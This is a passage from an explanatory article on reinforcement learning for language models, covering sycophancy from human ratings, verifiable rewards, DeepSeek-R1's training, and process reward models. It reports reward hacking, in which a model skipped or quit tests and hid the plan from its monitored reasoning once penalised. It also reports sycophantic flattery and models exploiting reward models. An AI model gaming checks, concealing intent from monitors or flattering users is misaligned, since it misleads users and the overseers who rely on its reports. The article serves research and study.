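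Unwarranted agreement is harder to measure than length, because a program has to recognise both that the user is wrong and that the answer goes along with the error. Many answers do this only by omission. If the program makes consistent mistakes, the model will learn to exploit those as well.

### Measuring truth separately

The most dependable safeguard is a measure of truth that doesn't depend on the rater's impression. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap when they instructed a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of its 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When the Claude 2 reward model made the selection, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With a perfect judge of truth,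 about 25% were, presumably because the model had written no truthful answers to those misconceptions.

Developers can also use such a measure only for testing, which does not change the training but shows when it has gone wrong. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even if users liked it in trials.

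Both uses are easiest where there is a fact to check. OpenAI wrote that one of its main lessons from April 2025 was how many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Advice on whether to quit a job or confront a parent can't be checked against a known answer, and the person asking may not know for months whether it was good. OpenAI first planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would tie the rating more closely to the consequences of the advice, but the rating would still come from the person who may have enjoyed the flattery.

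## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

For many questions in mathematics and programming, a developer can check automatically whether a language model's answer is right, without asking people to rate it. A reward based on such a check is called a *verifiable reward*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. A short script then gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 if it doesn't. To check a program, a script runs it on a few inputs with known outputs.

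OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) were the first successful models to rely on this training, and the rest of the industry soon followed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's method in detail. It also reports an experiment with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which first learned to predict text and then learned only from automatic checks, with no human ratings and no worked solutions to imitate.

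### One update with eight answers

DeepSeek's training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

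The group's average shows what the model usually achieves on that question. The program COACH similarly treats a trainer's praise as relative to the learner's usual performance.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a false start that the model later fixes, the update reinforces the false start too. Training separates useful steps from useless ones only over many questions, because useful steps turn up more often in correct answers. To keep training stable, one rule limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, and another adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

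### Five million answers

At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's score. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%.

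The answers also grew longer, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Some of the improvement depended on this extra length. When the developers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens after step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

Training took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours. At the rental price Guo and colleagues assume, this cost $202,000, or about four cents per answer. If people had judged the answers instead, at one minute each, they would have needed 89,000 hours, more than forty years of full-time work for one person.

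### The one-bit argument

Grading an answer pass or fail gives a model at most one bit of information on average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies this limit to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. A model that imitates text gets a signal from every token, so when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than imitation does.

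*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that GPT-4 has 3 bits of storage per token of its training text. If a model actually learned that much from each token, it could get 5.3 million bits from about a dozen novels.

If a model learns so little from reinforcement learning, a very small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by freezing a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and training only an add-on with 3 million. The training used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The add-on reached the same accuracy as training the entire model, but in imitation learning on large datasets, small add-ons lacked the capacity and did worse than full training. These results fit the one-bit argument, but the add-on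 would also be enough if the model already had most of the necessary skills and only had to use them more often.

When a model rarely succeeds, it learns little from being told whether its answer is right. The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this feedback with imitation, in which the model is shown the correct answer. An untrained model guessing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000 would gain 16.6 bits from seeing the correct word, but only 0.0002 bits on average from learning whether its guess was right. At a success rate of 50%, both kinds of feedback give one bit, and at higher rates right-or-wrong feedback gives more.

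Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero could solve a question 15.6% of the time, all 16 of its answers would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Smaller models have a harder time. In *VeriGate*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 46% of the questions in one standard collection and 83% in a harder one. After a full pass through the questions, the figures were still 40% and 78%.

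DeepSeek's early experiments also suggest that model size matters. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more did. But size isn't the only factor. A later 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% with this training, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version.

The essay also gives a reason not to judge the method by the number of bits. Most of what a model learns from ordinary text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a verdict is about whether the model did the task. Writers also rarely publish how they found and corrected their mistakes, so a model has few examples of this to imitate.

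When good examples exist, imitation can be far more efficient. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with automatic checks for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when it instead imitated 800,000 examples they had prepared with DeepSeek-R1. But most of those examples existed only because an earlier model had learned by trial and error.

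### The people who write the answer key

An automatic check needs a reference answer or tests that someone has to write, and in specialised fields few people can. But the developer can reuse them to grade many attempts, whereas a human comparison covers only one pair of answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, each question came up 1.6 times on average, with 16 answers each time, so the developer could grade about 26 attempts with one reference answer.

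Some researchers have tried replacing reference answers with the model's own most common answer. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. The five wrong attempts then get an advantage of +0.77 and the three right ones −1.29, so training makes the error more common. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that three models improved at first with this method and then rapidly got worse. Training stayed stable when they left out questions whose most common answer was wrong.

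They then obtained true answers for only 20% of the questions, chosen by a small program that predicted which majority answers were wrong and which corrections would change the update most. The results came much closer to those of training with every answer known. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, report that with only 10% of the labels, some of their methods beat fully labelled training on standard benchmarks. As in the Gemma experiment, it helps to choose which questions to label.

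### Training on one problem, or on coin tosses

Two results from 2025 made it less clear what this training teaches. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model from the Qwen family on a single problem. Its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. All but 8.6 percentage points of the gain came from giving answers in the required format. The model soon solved its training problem nearly every time but kept improving on other problems.

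One reference answer was enough here, but the model still attempted the problem a great many times. The method therefore needed far fewer labels than usual but about as many environment steps.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters using random rewards. It improved by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct and 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong solution.

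Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so something else must have caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues trace it to the rule that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Random rewards raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it, but the limit affects likely and unlikely answers differently, so the model's common habits become more common. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, and was more accurate when it did. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

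The same random rewards often had no effect on Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit. A large gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught it any mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab similarly used a Llama model in its first experiments because Qwen's developers had included text in its pretraining that improves performance at mathematics.

### Drawing out a skill or learning one

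Some researchers conclude that verifiable rewards only bring out what a model can already do. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. The gain is large if the model has one attempt, but it nearly vanishes with 32 attempts, because the untrained model would then solve the problem at least once with probability 0.97. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which the advantage of trained models shrank in this way. Other gains shrank once researchers used the same prompts for both models or removed test questions that had appeared in the training text.

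Tu and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In one project, long training with regular resets produced solutions that the researchers could not get by sampling from the original model, especially on problems where that model had done badly. Rewarding unlikely correct answers more heavily also increased the variety of proofs a model could find. Tu and colleagues regard training on checkable answers as effective but think many reported gains in reasoning are provisional.

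The two positions are closer than they seem. A learner that turns at random in the corridor of ten choices also produces the correct sequence about once in 1,024 episodes, so the strictest version of the sceptical argument implies that training only draws out a route it already knew. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, users will almost never see it before training, and for practical purposes, making it reliable is learning. The sceptical argument is stronger when the model already succeeds in 10% of attempts, because trying again would have worked too. The one-example and random-reward results come from small models that were already close to success, so they are weak evidence about long training on problems that a model very rarely solves at first.

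### Marking each step

A reward based only on the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches it through a lucky mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether judging each step would help. People gave about 800,000 labels to individual steps in a model's solutions, and the team used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts whether each step is right. They trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were correct.

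The researchers then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each problem and used each reward model to pick the best one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the other did so for 72.4%. The two were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller, better-matched experiment also favoured step labels. The test only involved choosing between finished solutions, so it didn't show that a language model would learn better from step scores.

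DeepSeek tried step scores in training and gave them up for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at this scale. Finally, the language model learns to exploit the process reward model, and retraining the reward model in response takes more computing. Guo and colleagues still found step scores useful for choosing between finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

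*VeriGate* (2026) combines the two signals so that step scores matter only when the automatic check has nothing to offer. If some answers in a group are right and others wrong, training proceeds as usual. If every answer is wrong, each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps:

credit for step j = score of step j + score of step j+1 + … + score of the last step

If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their credits are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, because each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The method then compares each credit with the average for the whole group, so the model can learn from a promising start even when the answer is wrong.

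The model with 7 billion parameters scored 0 to 3.6 percentage points higher on six tests than with final-answer checks alone, an average gain of about 1.6 points. Its rise from 6.7% to 10% on the AIME amounts to one more problem out of thirty. The smaller model gained 12.6 points on one test and little on most of the others.

Without the automatic check, training on step scores lowered accuracy. When the smaller model learned only from the product of its step scores, its accuracy on school mathematics was 31%, compared with 71% for ordinary training. On a set of especially hard questions, a model trained this way got an average score of 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 from an independent one, because it had learned to write tidy numbered steps that scored well with the training reward model. VeriGate's rule reduced this effect, with scores of 0.20 and 0.14,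 but both models still got fewer than 2% of those questions right.

In these experiments, another model scored the steps, and one of the two process reward models was trained without any human labels. The experiments therefore don't test careful human judgment of steps, which might be better but would cost much more.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems will become superhuman mainly by learning from the results of their own actions. In their account, earlier programs such as AlphaZero found new strategies for themselves, but only in games and simulations with a clear reward. Language models became far more general by learning from human text, but the field gave up much of a program's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

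They object to expert ratings because the expert judges an action "in absence of" its consequences. They propose *grounded rewards*, which measure those consequences. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a program for designing materials from measurements of strength.

They make the same point about imitating human reasoning. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, so a system that only imitated people could not move beyond the thinking it was trained on.

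"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof as evidence. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs helped the system get started but did not limit how far it could improve.

DeepSeek left out human solutions for a similar reason, suspecting that they might restrict what the model could discover. Its results give this mixed support. DeepSeek-R1, the company's main model, first imitated several thousand solutions in a readable, conversational style. It then scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but reached 79.8% after further training. On a Chinese mathematics competition, its final score was 78.8%, nine points below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The two models differed in many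 other ways, so the human examples may not explain either result.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine grounded signals to suit a user's goal, and that it could be corrected over time based on how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of independent learning.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI may well learn this way but thinks the proposal for controlling it would fail. A system that maximises a user's reported satisfaction has a reason to deceive or manipulate the user, and a sufficiently capable one could take control of the feedback itself. Correcting the reward whenever the user is unhappy doesn't help if the system can influence what the user reports. Byrnes considers it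 an open problem to find a reward that would make such a system care about people.

His objection concerns the goals the system would have, so it could be right even if Silver and Sutton are right about how much the system could learn. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp is a simple version of the problem, since it gained approval by affecting what the rater saw.

A grounded signal can also be a poor measure of what people want. Silver and Sutton list "likes" as a possible reward, but a similar signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, probably contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

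Real consequences can take a long time to arrive. A tutoring program would get its reward after a term, and a program that proposes climate policies might wait decades. Without a rater's early judgment, the learner also has to do all of the credit assignment itself, working out which of its actions led to the reward.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the check. In the textbook's example of a programming task, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. A program that returns 0 and 1 for inputs 0 and 1, and 55 for every other input, passes all three.

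Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, report that an OpenAI model learned more general tricks while being trained to write software. It made the program quit before the tests had run, or skipped the tests, in ways that the grading system counted as success. It often stated the plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for stating such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

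Better tests make it harder for a model to cheat. To prepare programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test inputs. The developers threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. These tests only guard against mistakes similar to known ones, and a model in training may find others.

An accurate check can also encourage a model to guess instead of answering "I don't know." If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. If wrong answers lost one point, guessing would score better on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

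Tu and colleagues compared how often models declined to answer factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left 81. On questions both attempted, DeepSeek-R1 got 34.6% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 27.5%. Between two models with 32 billion parameters, unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63, but accuracy on questions both attempted stayed at about 17%. A model trained only to imitate reasoning left 76 unanswered, so pass-or-fail rewards can't be the only cause of the drop.

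DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers mixed English and Chinese, which had no effect on whether the final answer was right. When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward slightly lowered performance but made the answers easier to read.

### Which signal trains what

Many tasks have no usable check. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because those written in ordinary language are hard to verify, though AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by writing proofs in a formal language. DeepSeek also made little use of tests for large software projects because they took so long to run. Other tasks, such as writing a poem, have no reference answer.

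DeepSeek-R1 therefore learned from several signals:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic and science questions | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | Tests |
| Helpfulness | Reward model fitted to 66,000 comparisons |
| Safety | Reward model fitted to 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe |

DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, compared answers for helpfulness. It judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers higher just for being long.

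The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. In an experiment that used these rewards for longer, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the same pattern in 2022. The developers could use automatic checks for thousands of steps because a fixed answer key is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

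Even a short period of preference training had a large effect on the tasks it was meant for. During the last stage, DeepSeek-R1's score on one test of open-ended answers rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. An AI model supplied the training comparisons, and AI models also judge tests of this kind, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the models share.

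*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar division of labour across the industry, with verifiable rewards used to improve mathematics, code and other work with a definite result, and preference training used for qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. Developers use far more training with verifiable rewards than they did before 2024, but reasoning models still go through a large amount of preference training.
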